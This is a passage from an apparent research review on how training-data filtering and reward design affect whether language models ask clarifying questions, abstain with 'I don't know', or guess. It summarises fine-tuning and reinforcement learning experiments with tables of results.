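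People don't always answer correctly, which makes questions less valuable. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a robot that must diagnose a fault before repairing it. The robot receives a penalty of 1 unit for the right repair, 10 more for a wrong one, and 3 for asking a question. If people always answered correctly, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis was less than 70% likely to be right. But the paper assumes that people give a right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% and a wrong one 5%, which lowers the threshold to 59%. Raising the penalty for a question to 6 lowers the threshold further, to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

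Wrong guesses can also be easy to fix. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can often correct an assistant after it acts, in which case asking first may bring no benefit. If fixing the chart took one minute instead of ten, guessing would lead to 0.3 minutes of fixing on average even at 70/30, and the assistant should guess and state its assumption.

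### Zhang and Choi's framework

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, built a test for models on this point about dominant readings. Their example is "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but seldom does. They treat each request as having a probability distribution over what the user meant, rather than labelling it ambiguous or clear. A system must score each request by how much a clarification would improve its response. It can then ask about only a limited share of requests, such as 10%, and it chooses those with the highest scores. The test measures how accurate the responses are after those clarifications.

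A model wastes a clarifying question when it would have interpreted the request correctly without asking, or when it will get the request wrong even after the user explains. In the second case, the model lacks knowledge of the subject, so knowing what the user meant doesn't help.

Their results with GPT-3, an older model, show that clarification helped less when dominant readings got more weight. On a set of questions that included many ambiguous ones, clarification raised accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8% when the researchers gave every reading equal weight. When they instead sampled readings to approximate what people usually meant, clarification raised accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%. The gain was smaller because GPT-3's first guess was right more often.

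Zhang and Choi also proposed Intent-Sim, a method for choosing which requests to ask about. The model writes a clarifying question, then generates ten answers that a user might give. A second model groups answers with the same meaning, and the method measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations. For a request to translate a sentence about something "on the trunk", 60% meant part of a car and 40% meant a storage chest. The second split is more even, so Intent-Sim would ask about the trunk first.

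Choosing when to ask was hard for these models even with Intent-Sim, a method designed for it. Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at identifying which requests clarification would help, across six combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance. When GPT-3 answered questions, however, clarifying the 30% of requests that Intent-Sim ranked highest brought 49% of the gain from clarifying all of them.

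Under this framework, the number of ambiguous prompts a filter discards overstates how much training to ask questions is lost. If a filter drops 100 ambiguous prompts and 60 have a dominant reading, at most 40 should have taught the model to ask. Tests can also exaggerate the value of asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that leaves out questions with one overwhelmingly likely reading and gives the remaining readings equal weight. That makes sense for testing whether models can clarify, but a model that asked as often in everyday use would probably ask too much.

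### Fine-tuning copies whatever the responses do

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate responses, so a filter's effect depends on which responses it removes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 900 are clear and come with direct answers. The other 100 are ambiguous with no dominant reading, so the right response to each would be a clarifying question.

Suppose first that 5 of the 100 responses ask a clarifying question and 95 guess what the user meant without asking. A model that imitated this data perfectly would ask a clarifying question for about 5% of ambiguous prompts. Removing the 100 prompts eliminates 5 examples of asking and 95 of guessing.

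Now suppose that 80 of the responses are questions and 20 are guesses. The same perfect imitator would respond to 80% of unclear requests with a question. This time the filter removes 80 examples of asking and leaves none.

After filtering, though, both datasets contain the same 900 clear prompts with the same direct answers, so they should produce models that ask about unclear requests at the same rate, r. The filter changes the rate of asking by r − 5% in the first case and r − 80% in the second. If r is 20%, the filter raises the rate by 15 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 60 in the second. Nobody can work out r by reading the filtered data, because it contains no examples of how to respond to an unclear request.

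Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found similar copying for questions that a model lacks the knowledge to answer. They fine-tuned three versions of a small Llama 2 model on trivia:

- In the first version, every training question came with its correct answer. The model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
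- In the second, the unfamiliar training questions came with "I don't know". The model increasingly gave that response to unfamiliar test questions.
- In the third, the same number of "I don't know" responses went to questions chosen at random. The model still used the phrase, but no more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones.

If clarifying questions work the same way, the ones in the training data have to follow prompts that call for them, and a filter that removes those prompts leaves nowhere to put them. The model must also be able to recognise such prompts. If it couldn't tell ambiguous prompts from clear ones, the best it could learn from the 80 questions would be to ask for clarification on a random 8% of all requests. The parallel is imperfect, since not knowing a fact differs from not knowing what someone meant.

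Fine-tuning also can't teach a model how large the penalty for asking a question is. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a model to copy an ideal questioner when working out which item a shopper means. They note that this kind of training treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally bad, because both are mismatches with the example. The resulting model asks just as often when the penalty for asking increases.

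### A reward for the final answer alone favours guessing

Reinforcement learning can take the drawbacks of a response into account, but a reward that checks only the final answer gives no credit for a clarifying question. Suppose 100 ambiguous prompts each have two readings, 70 of the users meant the likelier one, and the answer key matches what each user meant. A model that always guesses the likelier reading scores 1 on 70 prompts and 0 on the other 30, for an average of 0.7. A model that always asks a clarifying question averages 0 because it never gives a final answer.

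Suppose the model asks a clarifying question 80% of the time after fine-tuning and guesses otherwise. With a reward of 0.7 for a guess and 0 for a question, its average reward is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A guess earns 0.56 more than that average and a question earns 0.14 less, so training makes guesses more likely. Questions stay below average as long as the model sometimes guesses, so training keeps making them rarer until the model almost never asks.

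When a clarifying question scores 0, training on ambiguous prompts teaches the model not to ask, so removing those prompts gives some protection to the habit of asking. This protection is only partial, because a question also scores 0 on a clear prompt, where an answer might score close to 1. The model could learn from clear prompts to always answer, and then do the same with ambiguous ones.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about admitting ignorance. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. They argue that most benchmarks score this way and that developers optimise for them.

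The prediction depends on the reward. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer to a multiple-choice question and −3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was better on average, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

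Partial credit could do the same for clarifying questions. If a question scored 0.9, a model would do better by asking at 70/30, where a guess scores 0.7 on average, and by guessing at 95/5, where a guess averages 0.95. The threshold is the same as when a wrong guess leads to ten minutes of rework and a question takes one minute. But a flat 0.9 would also reward pointless questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) therefore scores a question by what it covers. A question earns 0.8 if it covers at least one missing point and 1.0 if it covers them all, but loses 0.8 if it covers none. Answering too early loses 2.0.

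The other solution is to let the conversation continue. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards a model only when its final answer is correct, but lets it ask for missing information first. Khebour and Krishnaswamy give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtract 0.1 for each question. With a 70/30 split, an immediate guess then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while asking a question that resolves the ambiguity leads to a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The comparison of 0.7 with 0 therefore holds only when the exchange ends with the model's first response.

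With rewards like these, a model learns from ambiguous prompts that asking questions increases its reward. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* creates such prompts by deleting details from complete requests, then rewards the model for the share of those details it recovers. Filtering that data for clarity would remove the examples that teach the model to ask.

In preference training, raters' rankings replace the answer key. If raters prefer guesses to clarifying questions, keeping ambiguous prompts here too trains the model not to ask, unless the labels also reflect how the conversation might continue. Labels based on simulated future turns do reflect this.

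### An experiment to isolate filtering

Researchers could separate the effect of removing ambiguous prompts from the effect of the responses by varying both. They could take the 1,000 prompts, write two responses to each of the 100 ambiguous ones (a good clarifying question and an answer that guesses the meaning without saying so), and then fine-tune four copies of the same model.

| Ambiguous prompts | Responses written for them | Predicted behaviour on new unclear requests |
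|---|---|---|
| Kept | Questions | Asks often |
| Kept | Guesses | Almost never asks |
| Removed | Questions | Asks at the baseline rate, r |
| Removed | Guesses | Asks at the baseline rate, r |

To keep the amount of data equal, the researchers would replace the removed prompts with clear ones for the same kinds of task. Both copies in the bottom half of the table then receive identical data, since the filter discards the responses along with the prompts. Any difference between them comes from randomness in training, so it shows how large other differences in the table must be to be meaningful. The missing number r is the rate at which both copies ask clarifying questions.

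The theory predicts that removing ambiguous prompts makes a model ask fewer clarifying questions if the discarded responses were questions, and as many or more if they were guesses. An experiment with only one kind of response would miss this difference. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable pattern in people, using a two-by-two design. In the study, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When the list of options was long, they chose clarifying questions more often if they didn't know the customer's taste. When the list was short, this uncertainty made no clear difference, and they more often listed every option.

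The test should include clear requests, requests with two equally likely interpretations, and requests with a 95/5 split between interpretations, which a good model would seldom ask about. Researchers should also record how often the model states its assumptions, since this could become more common even if questions don't.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so the second factor would be the reward. If the ambiguous prompts stay and only an immediate final answer earns reward, asking should fall almost to zero. If they stay and the reward counts an answer given after the user's reply, asking should rise on 70/30 requests but stay rare on 95/5 ones. If the prompts are removed, asking earns the model nothing extra under either reward, and whatever asking it learned earlier should persist or slowly decline. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions with both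 kinds of training.

### Could asking survive without the examples?

Nothing so far determines r. It could be high, and the best reason to think so is that pretraining data probably includes plenty of clarifying questions. People seem to follow something like the rule for asking. In a second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, participants imagined a friend telling them to get a pot from a cabinet. They rated themselves much more likely to ask which cabinet when there were two than when there was one. Across scenarios, they were somewhat more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. A system can also learn from people's clarifying questions what is worth asking. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) used questions people ask about each other's online posts to train a system that ranks questions by how useful their answers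 would be. A model that has learned these patterns might need no further examples.

Some existing models can make the estimates needed to decide whether to ask a question. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate what a user might want, simulate answers to possible questions and calculate whether asking was worthwhile. With no extra training, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a similar procedure for household tasks. It satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

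In both cases, however, an outside procedure determined whether the model asked. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues left the decision to ordinary reasoning models, the models asked less as their reasoning effort increased. So a model can have most of the ability to ask good questions without being disposed to ask them. These results can't show whether filtering matters, because the training data for GPT-4.1 and Gemini isn't public.

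Generalisation can also make a model less likely to ask. The 900 clear prompts in the example all come with direct answers, and a model could learn from them either to answer clear requests directly or to answer every request directly. The filtered data fit both rules equally well. If pretraining has taught the model to treat unclear requests differently, it may learn the first rule, and r will then be high. If not, even a few dozen well-placed clarifying questions in the training data might make a large difference.

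## Supervised fine-tuning experiments with ambiguous and messy requests

Experiments on teaching models to ask clarifying questions have mostly used thousands of example questions, and they have usually raised the rate of asking. Wu and colleagues, with their method for coding models, provide the most direct test of whether removing ambiguous prompts from training data stops models from asking.

The training data started with APPS, a public set of 10,000 programming problems. Google's Gemini rewrote the problems to be ambiguous (by leaving details open), incomplete (by cutting a condition) or inconsistent (by adding a contradiction). Gemini then compared each new version with the original and wrote questions whose answers would recover the difference. The questions did not mention that an original existed. This produced 29,896 unclear problems, roughly 10,000 of each type, each with a clarifying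 question as the target response.

The researchers used these pairs to fine-tune DeepSeek Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on unclear versions of problems from HumanEval, the test of short programs. In one problem, the function should return True if the list has two distinct elements "that", where the description breaks off. The original model silently guessed the rest and wrote code that looks for duplicates. The fine-tuned model pointed out that the description seemed incomplete and asked for the rest.

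| Result (%) | Before fine-tuning | After | After, with loss on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a question about an unclear problem | 24.12 | 57.42 | 63.61 |
| Asked a good question | 21.29 | 47.68 | 51.93 |
| Correct code for unclear problems, after any clarification | 41.95 | 35.30 | 29.38 |
| Correct code on ordinary HumanEval | 73.62 | 73.01 | 74.85 |

The last column shows a variant trained only to predict the clarifying question, not the problem text before it. A GPT model judged whether each response was a question and whether it was a good one. On a sample of 100 responses, its rates were within 12% of those from human raters.

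The fine-tuned model in the middle column was trained only on unclear problems followed by questions. A model that imitated this data perfectly would ask about every problem, including clear ones. But a question fails HumanEval's tests, so this model can have asked about at most 27% of the ordinary problems. DeepSeek Coder could probably already tell many clear problems from unclear ones, and training changed how it responded to the difference. Alternatively, the ordinary test may not have prompted the model to ask, whereas the training prompts explicitly offered a choice between asking and writing code. Fine-tuning increased the rate of asking much more than putting a few example questions in the prompt or telling the model to reason step by step did.

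The fall in correct code after clarification is harder to explain. It varied by type of problem in the variant with loss on answers only:

| Type of problem | Asked (%), before → after | Correct code (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 51.22 → 76.22 | 32.33 → 32.41 |
| Ambiguous | 15.24 → 62.80 | 48.05 → 23.71 |
| Inconsistent | 1.83 → 48.78 | 67.12 → 35.90 |

Accuracy fell most where the original model seldom asked questions and often guessed right, so many of the new questions were unnecessary. Unnecessary questions should only waste time, because the model should write code at least as well as before once it has an answer. One plausible reason it did worse is that the training examples ended with the question, so none of them showed how to use a reply.

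CodeQwen1.5 Chat, another coding model, never asked a question but still wrote correct code for 47.56% of the unclear problems, more than any other model in the comparison. Wu and colleagues suspect it had seen the test problems in training. If so, it could have filled in the missing details from memory, and its score is weak evidence of how well it infers what users mean.

### The missing comparison

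Wu and colleagues claim that models fail to ask clarifying questions because they are trained only on complete examples. Testing this would require fine-tuning a copy of DeepSeek Coder on the original APPS problems alone, with no unclear problems mixed in. They describe this baseline in their methods but report results only for mixtures containing 20% to 100% unclear problems.

DeepSeek Coder before fine-tuning can't stand in for a model fine-tuned on complete problems. Its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, and Wu and colleagues did not control how clear those instructions were. More training on complete problems could have raised or lowered its starting figure of 24.12%.

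A confusing number in the paper makes this gap easy to miss. The text reports that adding 2,191 unclear examples, the 20% mixture, raised the rate of asking from a baseline of 36.90% to 43.35%, but the same passage also gives 36.90% as the rate of good questions for that mixture. The tables put the original model's asking rate at 24.12%, so the 36.90% baseline looks like a copying error, and the gain was about 19 percentage points rather than 6.45. If 36.90% were the rate for a copy of the model trained on complete problems, it would be evidence against the paper's claim, because such training would have raised asking from 24%.

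### Asking for missing tool arguments

Models that use tools, such as a weather service or a customer database, provide a stronger comparison. A tool has required arguments, such as a city and a date for a weather service. If the user names no city, the model should ask for one instead of inventing it.

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) created incomplete requests from existing ones that each matched a tool. They picked one required argument, then had a language model rewrite the request without it and write a follow-up question asking for it. They used only tools with at least two required arguments, so that the rewritten request always kept some content. The training set has 2,000 of these requests, 2,000 complete ones where the model should call the tool, and 2,000 where the model should say that no available tool can handle the request.

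The researchers then trained three versions of a base model with 8 billion parameters. The first learned from general data and existing public tool datasets. The second learned from a similar blend with the new examples added. The third started from the first and added preference training on pairs of right and wrong responses.

| Type of request and response | Existing tool data | New examples added | Preference training |
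|---|---|---|---|
| Argument missing (1,062): asked for it | 288 (27%) | 752 (71%) | 681 (64%) |
| Argument missing: called the tool anyway | 738 (69%) | 284 (27%) | 259 (24%) |
| Nothing missing (1,295): asked needlessly | 20 (2%) | 132 (10%) | 148 (11%) |
| No suitable tool (1,295): asked a question | 359 (28%) | 372 (29%) | 249 (19%) |

Training on 2,000 follow-up questions and the other new examples improved performance by 44 percentage points on requests with a missing argument but reduced it by 9 points on complete requests. On a separate benchmark of correct tool calls, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.5% with the new examples but was 62.5% with preference training.

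In this test, the researchers checked which of four prepared responses each model assigned the highest probability. This method could favour models trained on similar phrasing. However, the gains were larger in a smaller test where the models wrote their own responses.

The first version comes closest in these experiments to a model trained without requests that have missing information. It is an imperfect control because one public tool dataset, Glaive v2, contains some of these requests. The model still asked clarifying questions 27% of the time, even though its training data contained few examples of asking.

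Results from other companies' models suggest the same thing. Ross and colleagues considered whether models trained mainly on successful tool calls would call tools too eagerly, but of the models they examined, only the Llama models clearly did. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters asked clarifying questions about 44 of the 1,062 incomplete requests (4%). A much smaller Qwen model asked about 634 of them (60%), and xLAM, a model specialised for tool use, asked about 640 (60%). But xLAM also asked questions about 30% of the complete requests, so its high rate partly reflects indiscriminate asking. Without the models' training data, nobody can say how much filtering contributed to these differences.

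### Using the answer is harder to teach

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts with both ambiguous and clear questions. Before training, both models almost always answered directly. Afterwards, the Llama model correctly asked for clarification on 68% of ambiguous turns and the Qwen model on 71%. As in the coding experiment, accuracy fell after training, though only by 1 or 2 points on clear turns, which the models should answer directly.

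Final answers improved much less. Even when the models were right to ask, the Llama model reached the correct final answer only 28% of the time and the Qwen model 18%. Part of the problem was the choice of question. A GPT model played the user and gave a useful reply only if the question matched the reference question in meaning, so a model could get credit for asking but get no useful reply. Adding synthetic turns to the conversations brought only modest gains, and changing the share of clarifying questions in those turns made little difference.

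Poelitz and McKenna (2025), in *Synthetic Clarification and Correction Dialogues about Data-Centric Tasks*, found a similar weakness with questions about tables. They removed a detail from the question, or a value or column from the table, and kept the example only if the model then failed. The coding data lacked this check, which shows that the missing information matters to the model's answer. In one condition, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters recovered in 64% of cases when it had to ask for the missing information, and in 78% when the user supplied it as a correction. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's trouble using the user's reply to form a new solution. They also report that training on such conversations made smaller models more accurate on tasks that needed clarification.

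Training on more examples of clarifying questions can even make a model's final output worse. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), fine-tuning on synthetic multi-turn conversations lowered scores on a writing task from 0.51 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.46 for a Qwen model. GPT-4o fine-tuned on real brainstorming sessions and meetings scored 0.57. These scores measure the quality of the writing, not how often the models asked questions, so the models may have asked more and still written worse. The quality of the training conversations seems to matter at least as much as whether they contain questions.

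### Messy requests and missing intent

Filters that select for clarity also remove prompts that are badly written but easy to understand. Suppose the dog's owner types "my dgo weihgs 12 kg, 5mg/kg prednisone, hwo much??" Despite the typos, the question can be answered (60 mg) because it includes the dog's weight. The original question was spelled correctly but couldn't be answered because it left the weight out.

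Typos, missing function words and scrambled grammar are surface noise. They usually leave enough evidence to work out one likely meaning, so the model should repair the request and answer it. When intent is missing, the request lacks that evidence, and the model can't recover, for example, a weight that the user never gave, however carefully it reads.

A request can be both messy and ambiguous, since a misspelling sometimes produces another real word. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of request in a dataset of questions about images. In "What type of invent might this be?", "invent" should have been "event". "Where is she sitting outdoors?" has no spelling error, but it doesn't make clear that the user wanted to know the city. Other questions could refer to several objects in the picture. The researchers paired all of these with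 clarifying questions, added clear questions with direct answers, and fine-tuned LLaVA, an open model that accepts images.

The 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose by 6.9 points on misspelled questions, compared with 3.5 on unclear references and 3.4 on unclear intent. Jian and colleagues suggest that the text and image together usually reveal the intended word, while the other two types of question still have several possible meanings. The trained model could therefore propose the right reading of a typo more easily, even though it was trained to ask about all three types.

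The gain came from asking clarifying questions. When the researchers made the trained model answer directly, its overall accuracy was 31.6%, about the same as before training, compared with 36.2% when it could ask. It asked for clarification on 45% of the ambiguous questions and, judging from its reported precision, only about 4% of the clear ones. A further round of preference training raised the rate on ambiguous questions to 54%, but it was 41% on ambiguous questions that people had written naturally. Models trained on artificial gaps may therefore be worse at noticing real ones, which matters because nearly all the experiments here use artificial gaps.

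Some requests only look ambiguous. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) collected examples such as "Price?" after a discussion of several products, where the user wants all the prices, and a question about "this division" after the user has already named it. A large language model had written many of these requests to be ambiguous, but human annotators found that the earlier conversation made their meaning clear. The training set has 967 truly ambiguous requests, 1,800 plainly clear ones and 742 that only look ambiguous. Small models fine-tuned on it learned to tell the three groups apart, and the best result was 96.6% accuracy.

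When He and colleagues trained without the clear requests that only looked ambiguous, accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply. This is one of the few experiments that removes examples instead of adding them. It suggests that filtering could also do harm by removing examples that might teach a model when not to ask a clarifying question. For instance, a filter that grades opening prompts might exclude "Price?" because it looks vague.

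### Fine-tuning on noisy instructions

Experiments with deliberately damaged prompts have the clean comparison that the coding study lacks, but they measure correct answers instead of questions. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned small coding models on about 30,000 programming instructions. One copy of each model saw the originals. Other copies saw versions with typos, odd capitals, synonyms, changed tenses or text translated into another language and back. Nearly all of this is surface noise. The researchers averaged the results over five models, one of them at two levels of numerical precision:

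| Correct code (%) | No fine-tuning | Original instructions | Damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test problems | 26.1 | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Damaged test problems | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning on the original instructions alone provided almost all of the improvement on damaged problems. On average, adding damaged training data raised scores on damaged problems by another half point and lowered scores on clean problems by one point. The effect on damaged problems varied by model, with one version of CodeLlama gaining 3.9 points and DeepSeek Coder losing 2.8. These results suggest that models will still learn to read bad typing fairly well if a filter removes prompts only because they are badly typed.

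However, some of the original instructions were incomplete. Liu and colleagues print one instruction to modify "a provided function" that doesn't include the function. The response mentions that the code is missing, then supplies a "corrected implementation" anyway. This example trains the model to continue without asking, even though it is in the half of the experiment that is meant to be clean.

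In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on about 123,000 examples, with damaged instructions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Some changes were superficial, such as typos and missing words like "the" and "of". Others deleted or replaced a quarter of the words at random, which could remove the point of the request.

Training on damaged instructions brought small benefits. When every test instruction was damaged, models trained only on damaged instructions scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than those trained on clean ones on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 0 to 3.2 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. In a separate trial, a Llama model trained on instructions with all the words shuffled did slightly better on several ordinary tests than one trained on the originals. Even with the words shuffled, the model could often infer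 the task from accompanying material, such as a paragraph to summarise or a list of options.

Four examples from Alajrami and colleagues show where this stops working. They asked a model trained on damaged instructions which sentence has the correct adjective order. It answered correctly when the question had typos or had lost only its function words. It failed when "sentence" and "order" were missing, and when "following" replaced "correct". These are too few examples to establish a rule, but they fit the distinction between repairing words and recovering intent. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) reports that models can often correct damaged instructions themselves before following them, and that on average this worked better than the other remedies tested.

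Training on instructions with deleted words could also teach models to guess missing details instead of asking about them. For example, if "Translate this sentence into French" loses its last word but the response stays in French, the model learns to choose a language the user didn't specify. Alajrami and colleagues damaged the instructions and kept the original responses, so their data may contain many such examples. They did not test whether the models became less likely to ask clarifying questions.

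### How close these studies come to testing a filter

Each study covers only part of the two-by-two experiment:

| Study | Ambiguous prompts with questions | Ambiguous prompts with guesses | Ambiguous prompts removed | Measured asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | Described, but no results | Yes |
| Ross and colleagues | Yes | No | Nearly, using existing tool data | Yes |
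| Su and Healey | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Jian and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Yes | No | No, only clear lookalikes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Only by accident | No, only surface noise | No |
| Alajrami and colleagues | No | Some, through deleted words | Partly, in the undamaged version | No |

The first five experiments show that models can learn to ask from examples, but not that filters had been removing such examples. In the tool experiment, a filter that discarded all the new examples would have lowered the rate of asking from about 71% to 27%. But Ross and colleagues had to write those examples because public tool datasets had so few, and they don't attribute the shortage to filtering; people may never have collected such examples.

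The column for guesses has the fewest entries. Researchers could start to fill it by giving unclear requests to the models that Alajrami and colleagues trained on 0% and 100% damaged instructions, and counting the clarifying questions each one asks. If damaged prompts with confident responses teach guessing, the model trained on 100% damaged instructions should ask fewer.

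## Reinforcement learning experiments with unanswerable and underspecified tasks

One reinforcement learning experiment comes close to the comparison that the fine-tuning studies lacked. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained copies of four open models on equally large sets of math problems, either with or without unanswerable ones. The copies trained only on solvable problems almost never responded that a problem had no answer. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, three of the four models did so most of the time.

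### How the problems became unanswerable

The researchers started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from competitions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable in one of five ways:

- Deleting key information. One problem describes a set of consecutive positive integers beginning with 1, gives the average after someone erases a number, and asks which number it was. The altered version doesn't say where the set begins.
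- Making key information ambiguous. The set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 becomes "the set of some positive integers".
- Adding unrealistic conditions. A clock showing 25:15 would count, though the researchers wanted subtler changes than that.
- Asking about something the problem never introduced. A problem about the hands of a clock at 2:15 ends by asking for "the previous angle".
- Deleting the question. The problem says that five consecutive integers starting with a have average b, and then stops.

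The o3-mini model chose whichever change suited each problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its changes and found about 87% correct. Some of the incorrectly changed problems probably still had answers, so training would sometimes have rewarded refusals to solve them.

The model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

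Each copy trained on a pool of about 40,000 problems, with unanswerable versions replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the originals, so the amount of data stayed the same, as it should in a test of filtering.

### What happened to refusals

The models seldom refused even before this training, with refusal rates between 0% and about 20% when averaged over three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused more often on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, but its rate there fell from 30% to 8% after training on solvable problems only. Shi and colleagues call this kind of drop the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement learning.

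The table shows refusal rates after training, first with solvable problems only and then with 10% unanswerable problems.

| Refusal rate (%), 0% → 10% unanswerable | Word problems (UMWP) | Altered competition problems | Factual questions (SelfAware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 |
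| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 |

On the problem about the erased number, for example, a copy trained on solvable problems assumed that the set contained 18 numbers, which nothing in the problem supports, and answered 37. A copy trained with unanswerable problems worked out that both the starting number and the size of the set were unknown, and replied "I don't know."

Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 88% and its Instruct version from 90% to 85%. The drops were larger, at 3 to 10 points, on a test of 40 problems from a 2023 competition, where 10 points is only four problems. The smallest model had the 10-point drop even though it had hardly learned to refuse, so excessive refusal probably doesn't explain that drop.

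That model, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed many more unanswerable problems. Its average refusal rate stayed around 15% with the 10% mixture but reached about 90% with 30% and 95% with 50%. A 1% mixture had little effect on any of the models, probably because training can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, and very few problems in that mixture called for a refusal. But larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

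Although the models had trained only on mathematics, they also refused far more of the unanswerable factual questions in SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so they didn't check whether the models also began refusing factual questions that have answers. Part of the gain could therefore be a general readiness to say "I don't know".

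### How far this bears on filtering

Removing every unanswerable problem from the 10% mixture would leave the solvable-only training set, which produces a model that almost never refuses. The fall from 30% to 8% also fits the theory that a habit fades when training stops rewarding it. These results are good evidence that the selection of training problems affects whether a model abstains.

This experiment is weaker evidence about clarifying questions, which were scored as failures. Asking "Which number does the set begin with?" earned a reward of 0, the same as an invented answer. Training on the mixture might even have made such questions rarer, but the researchers didn't count them.

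The experiment changed the reward along with the data. Models were rewarded for refusing unanswerable problems but never for refusing solvable ones. Ordinary training has no reward for refusing. Because rewarding only the final answer favours guessing, training on unanswerable problems with their original answer keys would probably have discouraged refusals. The experiment lacked a third copy of each model, trained on the 10% mixture with no reward for "I don't know". If that copy refused as rarely as the solvable-only copy, the reward would explain the improvement, and including unanswerable problems would not be enough to produce it.

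### Refusals that depend on an instruction

The instruction at the end of every prompt may matter even more. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of trivia questions and math problems. A quarter of the math problems were unanswerable ones from the dataset by Shi and colleagues.

A correct answer received 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing has the higher expected reward only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right. Developers can change this threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value r for "I don't know". Refusing then has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below (1 + r) ÷ 2, which is 50% if r is 0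 and 25% if r is −0.5.

In one version of the training by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the altered competition problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. They then trained a model with the instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the prompts and tested it without the instruction. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

This is surprising because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. The researchers conclude that refusal had come to depend on the instruction, and they advise developers to include one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. But they describe this test only briefly and don't report how often the model refused without the instruction before training. If that rate was already close to zero, the training failed to teach the model to refuse by default, rather than removing a tendency it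 already had.

People don't usually tell an assistant that it may say "I don't know", so the 81% in the experiment by Shi and colleagues may be much higher than the rate in ordinary use. Putting unanswerable problems back into training might restore a model's refusals when the prompt invites them without changing its default behaviour.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

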